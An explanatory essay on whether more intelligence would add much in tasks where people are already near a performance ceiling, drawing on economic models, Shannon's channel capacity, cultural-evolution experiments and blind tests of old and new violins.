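# Diminishing returns to intelligence: would superintelligence improve much on what humans already do well?

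## The claim that more intelligence would add little

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the idea that, beyond some level, each increase in intelligence improves results less. It comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Some writers argue that people already do some things, such as teaching, making things by hand and judging uncertain events, almost as well as anyone could, so even a far more intelligent system would add little. Their opponents answer that people misjudge how close they are to the limit, that small improvements can have large effects, and that a much more intelligent system would replace the old methods instead of refining them.

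The argument is short enough to state in full:

1. Every task has a ceiling, the best performance possible given its rules, the laws of physics and the available information.
2. In some activities, long practice has brought the best humans close to the ceiling.
3. Intelligence cannot lift performance above the ceiling.
4. Therefore, in those activities, greater intelligence can add only the small distance that remains.

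If *B* is the best human performance and *C* is the highest possible performance on the same scale, no amount of intelligence can add more than *C* − *B*. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, that there are limits to what intelligence can do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, but they still write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Heninger and Johnson argue in *The Power of Intelligence* that chaotic systems such as the weather make some predictions impossible for any mind. One commenter on their post agreed but still expected ample room above humans, because the limits of a superintelligence are a separate question from how it compares with people. The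 argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that people are already close to those limits.

### The terms, with examples

Since at least Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, philosophers have used the term for a system that beats humans in virtually all domains, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI, a system that is superhuman in one application and far below human ability elsewhere. A program that set better spelling exercises than any teacher but could do nothing else would be a savant. A superintelligence would have to plan lessons better than the best teacher, design chairs better than the best cabinetmaker, and do as well in nearly everything else that takes thought. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the system to outperform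 large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

A mature practice is an activity that many people have refined over a long time, so its best methods change slowly. Examples include teaching children to spell and cutting a dovetail joint, the interlocking corner of a wooden drawer.

A lesson on twenty spellings reaches its ceiling when every pupil gets all twenty right, and the drawer reaches its ceiling when the joint has no gaps, or as close to that as possible with wood that swells and shrinks with the weather.

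Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. If the best teacher's pupils spell an average of 19 out of 20 words correctly, the headroom is one word. If the best joiner leaves gaps of a tenth of a millimetre and the wood would permit half that, the headroom is a twentieth of a millimetre. These figures depend on the choice of measure, which people usually leave unstated when they call a practice nearly perfect. The same spelling lesson may have much more headroom if we measure how many minutes the pupils need, or how many of the words they can still spell a year later.

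Heninger and Johnson describe two ways a superintelligence could have little room to improve on human performance. A task can be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. In the hard case, people may perform poorly and still be close to the best possible performance, so human failure alone doesn't prove that there is much room to improve.

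The marginal return to intelligence is the extra performance or value gained from a little more intelligence, with everything else held fixed. A shrinking marginal return does not imply a ceiling. If performance rose with the logarithm of intelligence, each tenfold increase in intelligence would add the same amount of performance, without limit. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence, and the choice of scale changes how steeply returns appear to fall. Headroom is a better test than the shape of the returns curve because it is a distance in performance, which can be measured without a unit of intelligence.

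### Three relations that are easy to confuse

People arguing about the limits of AI often conflate three questions: how much intelligence a given amount of work on AI will produce, how much performance a given amount of intelligence will produce, and how much a given level of performance is worth.

Research on the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, examines how effort turns into intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models this with the equation dA/dt = f(A), where *A* is some measure of an AI's cognitive capability and its rate of improvement depends on its current level. Ord expects the growth to flatten eventually and lists several kinds of ceiling at which that could happen. Most of them, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, restrict how intelligent a system can become,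 but one restricts what intelligence can do once it exists. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose at a game whose rules favour the other side, and might face prediction problems that no one can solve.

How fast AI improves is a separate question from how much the improvement would matter. AI might improve enormously within a year and still make no difference to a spelling test on which pupils already score nineteen out of twenty. Or progress might be slow, with each gain in capability requiring ten times as much computing power as the one before, while every gain transformed medicine. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat the returns to computing power as an open question, separate from the fundamental limits on what any intelligence could achieve.

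Diminishing returns to intelligence, as discussed here, concern the other two steps, from intelligence to performance in a task and from performance to value. These two also need to be separated, because better performance adds more value in some tasks than in others. Making a drawer's joints tighter than the eye can see adds nothing to its price, whereas a slightly better diagnosis may save a life.

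In 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith observed in his newsletter Noahpinion that machines had become smarter than people in many respects and yet "the world remains much the same", with no great disruption of employment and decent but unremarkable productivity growth. Smith considers the explanation that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He also quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who thinks the machines perform well but governance and other frictions make institutions slow to turn that performance into value. Smith's observation fits both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other. The essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that even gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

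### Who makes the claim

The most developed form of this claim comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They also see "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI could leave humans far behind, as it does in chess. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning the error that would remain even for an ideal reasoner with the same information, and that people are already close to it. They give forecasting political events and persuading people against their own interests as examples.

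Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* list three kinds of limits to human ability, each with an example: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing), and limits of knowledge (medical research). Narayanan adds that most tasks are not like chess. In a 2025 podcast interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Narayanan said that doctors are limited by what medical research has learned about the body and drugs, not by slow thinking, so a faster thinker with the same knowledge would do little better. Narayanan said writers have already reached the limit of their skill, since "it's not even clear what it means to be a better writer".

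Neither example fully supports the argument. The doctors are near a ceiling only while medical knowledge stays fixed. Medicine could improve enormously before it reached the limits of what human bodies allow, and a more intelligent system might achieve some of that improvement by doing better research. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Steve Newman quotes in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, answer that such knowledge will probably require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will not let those multiply at the speed of software. That may well be right, but then the limit is experiments rather than intelligence, and the question is how much a more intelligent system could gain by choosing experiments better. The remark about writers has a different weakness. If nobody can say what better writing is, the room for improvement is undefined, and calling it small goes beyond the evidence.

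Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, used biology to dispute the second premise. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just at the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was never about biology. They said people are as capable as they are because of accumulated knowledge, training and tools, including AI, and these keep improving. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. If human ability includes whatever AI a person can use, a machine can never get far ahead of a human who has one. Genewein and colleagues likewise noted that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. They therefore chose a fixed human benchmark of tens of thousands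 of coordinated experts, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor's allowance of "simple automated tools" also limits the technology humans can use, though less exactly.

"Superintelligence" usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically all tasks. If most tasks leave little room to improve on the best humans, no such system could exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call the concept incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The dispute can continue without agreement on the definition. Heninger and Johnson, for instance, define a superintelligence by what it has, such as arbitrarily large memory and computing power, and then ask what it could do.

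François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring machine capabilities, reaches a similar conclusion. In posts of March 2026, which Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet argues that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a quantity that can grow without end, like the height of a tower. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further work hardly changes its shape. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* explains that the conversion is from experience into general models that work in new situations. A system with a better ratio needs fewer examples to learn the same thing.

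An optimum of this kind does exist in theory. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical agent that is optimal on average over all tasks a computer could represent and that sets a bound on how much any system can learn from given data. No computer can run AIXI, and the bound doesn't show how near people are to it. Chollet concedes that smart individuals are not quite at the optimum. He also grants that machines have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these advantages from external tools. Such advantages matter because performance in a task depends on speed and memory as well as on how efficiently a system learns from data. Towell agrees that humans learn efficiently from few examples but denies that this makes them nearly optimal overall, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method can be best on all possible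 problems. A mind shaped by the problems of ancestral life may be close to optimal on those problems and far from it on others.

Smith's version of the claim is the most modest. In a post about a year before Chollet's, Smith suggested that humans specialise in a few abilities (finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into judgement, and expressing the result in words) and may have come close to the theoretical maximum in those. Smith wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like "a fairly smart normal dude" on where to get lunch. On this view, AI will overtake Tao in mathematics but may never be much better than thoughtful people at choosing lunch.

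Tao's ordinary advice about lunch shows only that mathematical talent does not carry over to choosing restaurants, and some other talent might help a great deal. Still, if great general ability makes so little difference to people's everyday choices, that is some reason to expect low returns to intelligence there. Similarly, Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reports that software that computes the best choice from explicit criteria rarely beats an experienced expert, even on restricted economic and engineering problems. Heylighen nonetheless allows that future AI may make better decisions than people do. And Smith still expects large productivity gains from AI, just because machines can be copied and can handle far more data than a person.

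### The strong and the weak version

These writers defend different versions of the claim. The strong version is that humans already perform near the best possible level in nearly all important tasks. Narayanan came close to it in the EFF interview, predicting that in "the vast majority of tasks" AI would not become much better than human professionals. The weak version is that humans perform near that level in some tasks. Smith holds a form of it, and so do Heninger and Johnson, who add that many tasks undoubtedly leave plenty of room to outperform humans. Chollet's position fits neither version because it concerns intelligence itself rather than performance on tasks, but it leads towards the strong version if external tools really do make up for speed and memory.

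A few superhuman machines do not refute the strong version of the claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the opposite working assumption, that there is "no human ceiling" at which AI progress must stop. It first supports this by pointing out that AI has already surpassed people in several clearly defined tasks. This shows that humans are not at the limit in every task, but Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed they were, and they themselves make an exception for chess. A large AI lead in many important tasks outside games, over trained human teams with simple tools and the same information, would count against their view. If AI keeps gaining such leads in fields where experts had thought they were near the limit, the strong version is wrong, even if AI gains no such lead in some other tasks.

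Newman, in Second Thoughts, reports the argument that if chance genetics occasionally produces an Einstein, a machine free of biological constraints might be even more intelligent. Newman finds this plausible but speculative, and suggests that the world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

The weak version is almost impossible to refute in general, because it is already true of tic-tac-toe. It is worth testing only for a specified task and measure. Any performance well above the human best so far under the same conditions, by a machine or a later generation of people, would then be evidence against it. A mathematical proof that much better play or a much faster method exists would also count. Evidence for it is harder to get. A record that has stood for a century may mean that the ceiling is close, or only that everyone has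 been improving the same method. Telling these apart requires working out the best possible result independently of what people have achieved, which can be done only for some tasks.

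## What limits the gain from more intelligence

To judge how close people are to a ceiling, it helps to know what causes it. Sometimes nothing better than the current best exists. Sometimes a better result exists but has little extra value, or would take more computation than anyone could carry out. Often the result also depends on something other than thinking, such as the two weeks a cell culture takes to grow. Each limit leaves different evidence, and some disappear when people change the method.

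### Tasks with little headroom

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists three kinds of task that seem to leave little room to improve on human performance. She guesses that the room is large in the domains that matter most, but calls the question open.

In some tasks, we know what the best possible performance is, and people can get close to it. Tic-tac-toe is the standard example. Two players can fill the nine squares in only 362,880 different orders, so a computer can check them all and show that neither side can force a win. A careful ten-year-old can therefore draw every game against a superintelligence.

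Grace's other example is Rubik's cube, which machines cannot solve much more reliably than the best humans, because practised solvers hardly ever fail. Machines have much more room to improve on humans in number of turns and speed. In 2010 a team that included the programmer Tomas Rokicki proved by computer that no position of the cube needs more than twenty turns. Speed-solvers usually take fifty or more, since they choose sequences they can recognise and carry out quickly. The fastest people need about three seconds, and machines built for the purpose need well under half a second.

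A complete search can show that a task belongs in this group, as it does for tic-tac-toe. So can a proof, or a scale with a natural maximum, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%.

Grace's second group contains tasks in which people already get most of the value. A fork, for example, is useful mainly because of its handle and prongs. Grace supposes that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. If so, a perfect fork would be about 1.05 times as valuable as an ordinary one (1/0.95). A superintelligence might design in an afternoon every improvement that human designers would have made in the next century, but together they would add only about 5%.

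The 95% figure is only an illustration. One way to estimate the real figure is to see what people will give up for the best version of a thing. If diners who have tried the finest forks are just as happy with ordinary ones, the remaining value is probably small. This method works only for improvements that people have already tried. It leaves out features no one has thought of, so it tends to underestimate the room for improvement.

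In the third group, better performance is possible, but the work needed to reach it grows too fast. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a player who moves a thousand times faster can move a stack only about ten discs taller in the same time, and a player a million times faster can move one about twenty discs taller. Insight can't reduce the number of moves, because the shortest solution is already known.

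Strict proofs of difficulty are rare for practical problems. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through any set of cities, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. The difficulty also concerns exact answers in the worst case. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and ordinary software often gets within a few per cent of the best route. If a delivery firm's routes are already within 2% of the shortest, a perfect solver could save it at most 2% of the distance, however hard it is to find the shortest routes.

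Grace also puts chaotic systems such as the weather in this group.

### Proven bounds

Communication over noisy channels is a rare case where theorists proved a ceiling first and engineers then approached it. A radio signal picks up noise on its way, and the receiver mistakes some of the bits. An error-correcting code adds extra bits so that the receiver can find and repair the mistakes. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every such channel has a capacity. For a channel with a bandwidth of *B* hertz, a signal of power *S* and random noise of power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

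C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A channel with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Codes exist that make errors as rare as anyone likes below that rate, but no code can do so above it.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones. For about four decades, the codes in use typically needed at least 50% more power than the theoretical minimum. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came within 0.7 decibels of that minimum, or about 17% more power. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues reported a code that came within 0.04 decibels in simulation, or about 1%. Even a perfect engineer could reduce the power needed by only about another 1%.

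Chung's code still left room for improvement on other measures. It worked on blocks of about ten million bits, which would cause too much delay in a telephone call, and decoding it took a lot of computation. Shannon's formula also gives the limit only for a given bandwidth, signal power and noise level, so a telephone company can go far beyond the capacity of one radio link by building more masts or laying fibre.

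A proof of a limit applies only to the quantities and conditions in the theorem, and it doesn't show that anyone is near the limit. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but today's chips use millions of times that much for a single arithmetic operation. For now, the minimum has little effect on what chip designers can achieve.

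### Inputs other than thinking

Most work has no theorem of this kind, and the more common limit is a shortage of something other than thinking that a result also needs, such as time, data or materials. These are called complementary inputs. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, centres on this limit. Amodei compares it to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Economists study the marginal returns to labour, land and capital, and Amodei proposes studying the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way. The essay lists five factors that limit intelligence or have to accompany it.

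One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have produced results. Suppose a project has twelve rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months of growing cells. It takes 36 months. If unlimited intelligence made the thinking instantaneous but changed nothing else, the project would still take 24 months, making it 1.5 times as fast. People can detect this limit by checking a project diary for the share of time they spend waiting.

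A lack of data also limits the gain. Particle physicists have many theories, Amodei writes, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. When several explanations fit every observation, a better reasoner might think of a new one or notice that an old one contradicts itself, but could not tell which of the remaining explanations is true without new observations.

Amodei also lists intrinsic complexity, which includes chaotic systems, and physical laws, such as the speed of light and the number of transistors that fit on a chip before they become unreliable. The remaining factor is human constraints, since laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do with a good idea. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked well but had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. This explanation is plausible when a technique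 succeeds in places that allow it and remains rare elsewhere. But differences in cost can produce the same pattern, so one would have to compare places where the technique costs about the same.

Grace describes one more input, the knowledge and tools that other people have accumulated. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a single system somewhat smarter than a person to match what a whole society produces. The argument is weaker against many such systems working together. Grace also thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows.

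Despite the limits on this list, Amodei expects AI to make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. Amodei considers the view that intelligence adds little as implausible as the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days. The main evidence is the history of tools such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes generally. Amodei adds that a few researchers make most such discoveries, often several each, and that many of the projects were small and poorly funded. This suggests that ingenuity was scarcer than equipment.

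The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from successful cases. Once we know which of the many neglected facts mattered, a discovery looks as if someone could have made it earlier. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may have better laboratories and colleagues as well as more skill. The tenfold figure is Amodei's guess, and he is much more doubtful about 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

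In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, a 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, Amodei contrasts chess and Go, where the "intelligence ceiling is extremely high", with the real world, which "has a lot of limiters" (quoted in the discussion post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*). He doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective on some problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. Amodei is describing diminishing returns far above the human level, so he can still expect AI to achieve far more than people have.

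### A model in which returns level off

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu model the same idea mathematically for the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence part, *I*, which people could do remotely, and a physical part, *P*, which requires bodies, machines or presence. Surgery counts as physical even though it demands a lot of thought.

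Total output in the model is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ determines how easily one part can replace the other. With τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If both inputs equal 1, output is 1. If intelligence rises to 10 while the physical input stays at 1, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. With intelligence at 100, output is 1.98. Output never passes 2, because 0.5/*I* can only shrink towards zero.

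The formula also shows that physical input has become the scarce factor. When *P* is 1 and *I* is 10, a small addition to the physical input raises output a hundred times as much as an equal addition to intelligence. Doubling the physical input also doubles the ceiling, from 2 to 4, so the limit holds only while the physical input is fixed.

Whether output has a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another and equals 1/(1 − ρ) in this model. Output levels off when the elasticity is below 1, meaning the inputs are complements, but not when it is 1 or higher. The following table holds the physical input at 1 and weights both inputs equally.

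| Elasticity of substitution | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but only the first has a ceiling.

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, since factory workers do physical work as well as think. Kording and Marinescu's weight of 0.2 for the physical part is meant only to illustrate a possible path of wages. In *Intelligence saturation*, an essay for general readers, Kording writes that everything depends on how far physical and intelligence outputs can replace each other, and that economists should be measuring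 this.

The missing measurement matters a great deal. If both inputs start at 1 and the physical input stays there, the ceiling is τ^(1/ρ). With the paper's main values, that is about 11 times the starting output. The paper also tries other values of ρ, and the ceiling is 5 times the starting output at ρ = −1 and nearly 10 million times at ρ = −0.1. Both results count as saturation, but the second ceiling would be too high to matter in practice. The claim that more intelligence would add little therefore needs evidence that the ceiling is low, which the model alone cannot provide.

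Kording and Marinescu also cite several observations that fit diminishing returns. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. By one estimate, research productivity, or how much each researcher contributes to growth, has been falling by 8 to 10% a year. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, despite the enormous increase in computing power. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a survey of Americans in late 2024 found time savings of 1.4% across the whole working-age population.

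None of these findings isolates the mechanism in the model. Pay depends on luck, occupation and bargaining as well as performance, and all the earners are human, so they cover a narrow range of ability. Falling research productivity is better evidence, because it concerns results instead of income. A given amount of research now yields less. But the added researchers have roughly the same ability as the existing ones, and a much more capable researcher might do something different. The chatbot figures come from early tools in workplaces that had not yet reorganised around them.

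### Whether intelligence can replace the scarce input

The model holds the physical input fixed while intelligence grows. Critics of this kind of argument reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would work on whatever is scarce.

Kording and Marinescu treat physical work as hard to automate because robot prices have fallen much more slowly than AI prices. They note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of a given AI task has recently been halving about every six months. A reader of Kording's essay replied that the main limit on robots may be poor control software, not their motors and joints. If so, better AI would also produce more physical work, and *P* would rise along with *I*.

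One could test whether intelligence or hardware limits a robot by having a person operate it remotely. If the operator can make it fold laundry or wire a house, the hardware is already good enough and the robot lacks intelligence. The hardware is at fault if even a skilled operator fails. AI might help engineers design better hardware, but building it would still take factories and materials.

Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might replace people in much physical work. They suggest dividing the economy instead into tasks machines can do cheaply and tasks they can't. The mathematics would still work, but the limit would then come from whatever machines could not yet do, and that category might keep shrinking.

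The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of essential tasks. If a machine did all but one of them in unlimited quantity, total output would still be finite, because the last task would limit it. They call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that a desktop computer today gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

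Their study of past growth, however, also shows how much substitution can achieve. They estimate that about 87% of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with the machines doing those tasks improving at their historical rate. Most of the growth therefore depended on extending machines to new tasks. The estimate relies on a list of which tasks were automated and when, which they got by querying an AI research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also describe the paper's numbers as preliminary.

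In the model that Jones and Tonetti use for the future, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks together. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. This seems right, since improving those tasks is worth the most, but strong incentives do not guarantee success. Drug companies already have a strong incentive to shorten clinical trials, yet trials are still slow.

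The dispute about experiments is similar. In the project with twelve rounds of cell culture, instantaneous thinking saved only a third of the time. If a better scientist could learn as much from four well-chosen rounds as others learn from twelve, the project would take 12 months instead of 36, even with a month of thinking per round. Instantaneous thinking would reduce that to 8. Greater intelligence can't shorten the two months of cell growth in this example, but it can reduce the number of rounds. Amodei allows for this gain, noting that AI might design better experiments and learn more from each.

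It is unclear how far the number of experiments could fall. One commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle most experiments only save computation. Others replied that the laws don't specify the starting point, so even a mind with the computing power to derive biology from physics would have to know what a dog is before it could say anything useful about dogs. The first commenter agreed that simulating bodies from basic physics would be impractical, but still expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do.

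Researchers could test both views by giving an AI system, or a team of scientists, only the data available before a known discovery. They could then count the further experiments the system or team requests before reaching it, and compare that with the number the original discovery took. The test would be fair only if the participants did not already know the answer, which is hard to ensure with a system trained on modern texts. Needing almost as many experiments would favour Amodei's emphasis on delay, while needing far fewer would show that much of the delay came from choosing the wrong experiments.

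### Limits on the task and limits on the method

Kording's essay explains saturation with a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely capable. The player still misses some balls because muscles contract at a fixed rate. That is a real limit for a human body, but if the task is only to hit the ball, a machine with faster arms is not bound by it.

Something similar applies to Grace's remark that people are already close to the limit in extracting energy from fuel. A good gas boiler turns more than 90% of the energy in its fuel into useful heat, and no boiler can exceed 100%, so a homeowner can gain very little from a better boiler. But a power station can burn the same gas and turn about half its energy into electricity, which can run a heat pump. The pump draws additional heat from the outdoor air and typically delivers about three units of heat for every unit of electricity. The house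 then receives about 1.5 units of heat for each unit of energy in the gas, so even a perfect boiler would be well short of the limit for heating a house.

The boiler is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it much, though a very different method might be better. Grace's fork may be another. The 95% estimate is relative to the best a fork could do, and something other than a fork might be better at getting food from plate to mouth. The difference is presumably trivial for most diners, but the estimate doesn't measure it.

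Experts can mistake the limit of one method for the limit of the problem, even when they have a theorem. After Shannon's proof, engineers developed sequential decoding, which searches for the most likely message step by step. Above a rate called the cutoff rate, which is well below the channel's capacity, the average amount of searching grows without bound. Many engineers came to regard the cutoff rate as the practical limit of reliable communication. Turbo codes passed it in 1993 by using a different decoding procedure, which the theorem doesn't cover. Robert Gallager had invented the family of codes that Chung later used by about 1960, but computers were then too weak to make them practical, and most engineers neglected them for three decades.

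To avoid the same mistake elsewhere, one can define the task by its result, not by how people achieve it, and then list what the supposed limit assumes. The cutoff rate assumes sequential decoding, and the 100% limit assumes that all the heat comes from the fuel. Shannon's capacity assumes only a channel with a given bandwidth, power and noise. A superintelligence could drop the first two assumptions and still do the same task, but it would need a different channel to exceed Shannon's limit.

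## Crafts and manual skills

People who think a craft is close to its ceiling usually point to its history, since no theorem limits how good a violin can be in the way Shannon's theorem limits how fast a radio channel can carry information. They argue that thousands of makers have spent centuries copying what worked and dropping what didn't, so most of the good ideas should have been found by now. The argument doesn't depend on the makers having been clever, because a craft can improve for centuries without anyone knowing why its methods work.

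### How copying improves a craft

Handmade copies of a musical instrument always differ slightly from the original. If players prefer some of the copies, and makers use those as their next models, the instruments gradually come closer to what players like. This works even if makers and players are all wrong about why players prefer those copies.

*The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) traced such a drift in sound holes, the openings in the front of the instrument. At the violin's lowest resonance, air moving in and out of these holes strengthens the low notes. The researchers worked out how air flows through a hole of any shape and found that most of it passes close to the edge. For the same area of wood removed, a long, thin hole therefore strengthens the low notes more than a round one.

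Over about 700 years, makers of fiddles and violins lengthened the edge of the sound hole without having a theory of why it helped. Tenth-century fiddles had round holes, which gave way to half-moons, c-shapes and then the f-shaped holes of the violin makers of Cremona, in Italy. For the same area, the edge became about three times as long, and the hole's conductance, which measures how easily air moves through it, rose by about 50%. The power radiated at the instrument's air resonance grows roughly with conductance to the power of 1.7, so it about doubled (1.5^1.7 ≈ 2). Measurements of 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops show that f-holes became about 30% longer between 1560 and 1745, which raised the estimated power by another 60%.

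Nia and colleagues tested whether this required planning by comparing the speed of change with the random variation between copies. A maker who picked the better of two recent violins as the next model could have changed the design more than ten times as fast as the Cremonese makers did. Copying errors and a slight preference for better violins were therefore enough to explain the change. Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Nicholas Makris* that "if you try to replicate an instrument, you'll always have a little error". The makers may still have planned some of the changes, because small deliberate steps would have left the same record.

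Two Frenchmen, Félix Savart in 1817 and François Chanot in 1819, designed new violins from their ideas about acoustics. Researchers have calculated that Savart's sound holes radiate 23% less power than the traditional f-hole, and Chanot's 17% less. These failures are only weak evidence that intelligence adds little to a mature craft, because neither man had a correct theory of sound holes. With the theory published in 2015, a computer can quickly compare shapes that workshops took centuries to try, so better understanding could have saved most of that time.

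Violin f-holes lengthened fastest near the end of the period, in the workshop of Guarneri del Gesù. A craft close to its limit should have been slowing down by then, so the record doesn't show that the makers had reached one. The gains were also modest. Doubling the acoustic power adds three decibels, an audible but undramatic difference, and MIT notes that air resonance is only a small part of how a violin works.

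### An experiment with a known ceiling

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues reported an experiment on improvement by copying. They knew the best possible result in advance. Students in Lille, France, adjusted a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could sit in twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. A wheel spins more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it starts faster when its centre of mass is in the right place. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

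Across 14 chains, the first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds to cover the track. The fifth students' final wheels averaged 145.7, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. In 25 attempts, the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap. Even a perfect designer could then have made the wheels only about 6% faster.

Their understanding did not improve. After their attempts, students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would win. The average score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

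In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor and 18 received an irrelevant one. A theory about one factor narrowed the students' search. Those who had read only about keeping weights near the axle mostly tried balanced wheels, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had read nothing.

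The result shows that incomplete theories don't help much, but six students are too few to show how much a complete one would help. Someone who knew the mechanics could have calculated a nearly perfect setting before the first attempt. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who had no part in the study, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the students must have understood something, because they had avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects.

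The 6% room for improvement also applies only to this wheel on this track. Participants could not change the axle or use a ball instead.

### Blind tests of old and new violins

Many players believe that the Cremonese makers made violins as good as a violin can be, and the prices of old Italian violins reflect this. Claudia Fritz, an acoustician, and Joseph Curtin, a violin maker, tested the belief with several colleagues.

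In the first test, in 2010, 21 experienced violinists wore dark goggles in a dimly lit hotel room and tried three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. The old violins were together worth about $10 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. Thirteen of the 21 players chose a new violin when asked which one they would like to take home, and the least popular of the six was a Stradivari.

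After critics objected to judging concert instruments in a hotel room, the team had ten well-known soloists try six old and six new violins in a rehearsal room and a concert hall. Six chose a new violin to replace their own on a concert tour, and the soloists' guesses about which instruments were old were no better than chance. In later tests in Paris and New York, listeners in the hall also preferred the new violins on average and thought their sound carried better.

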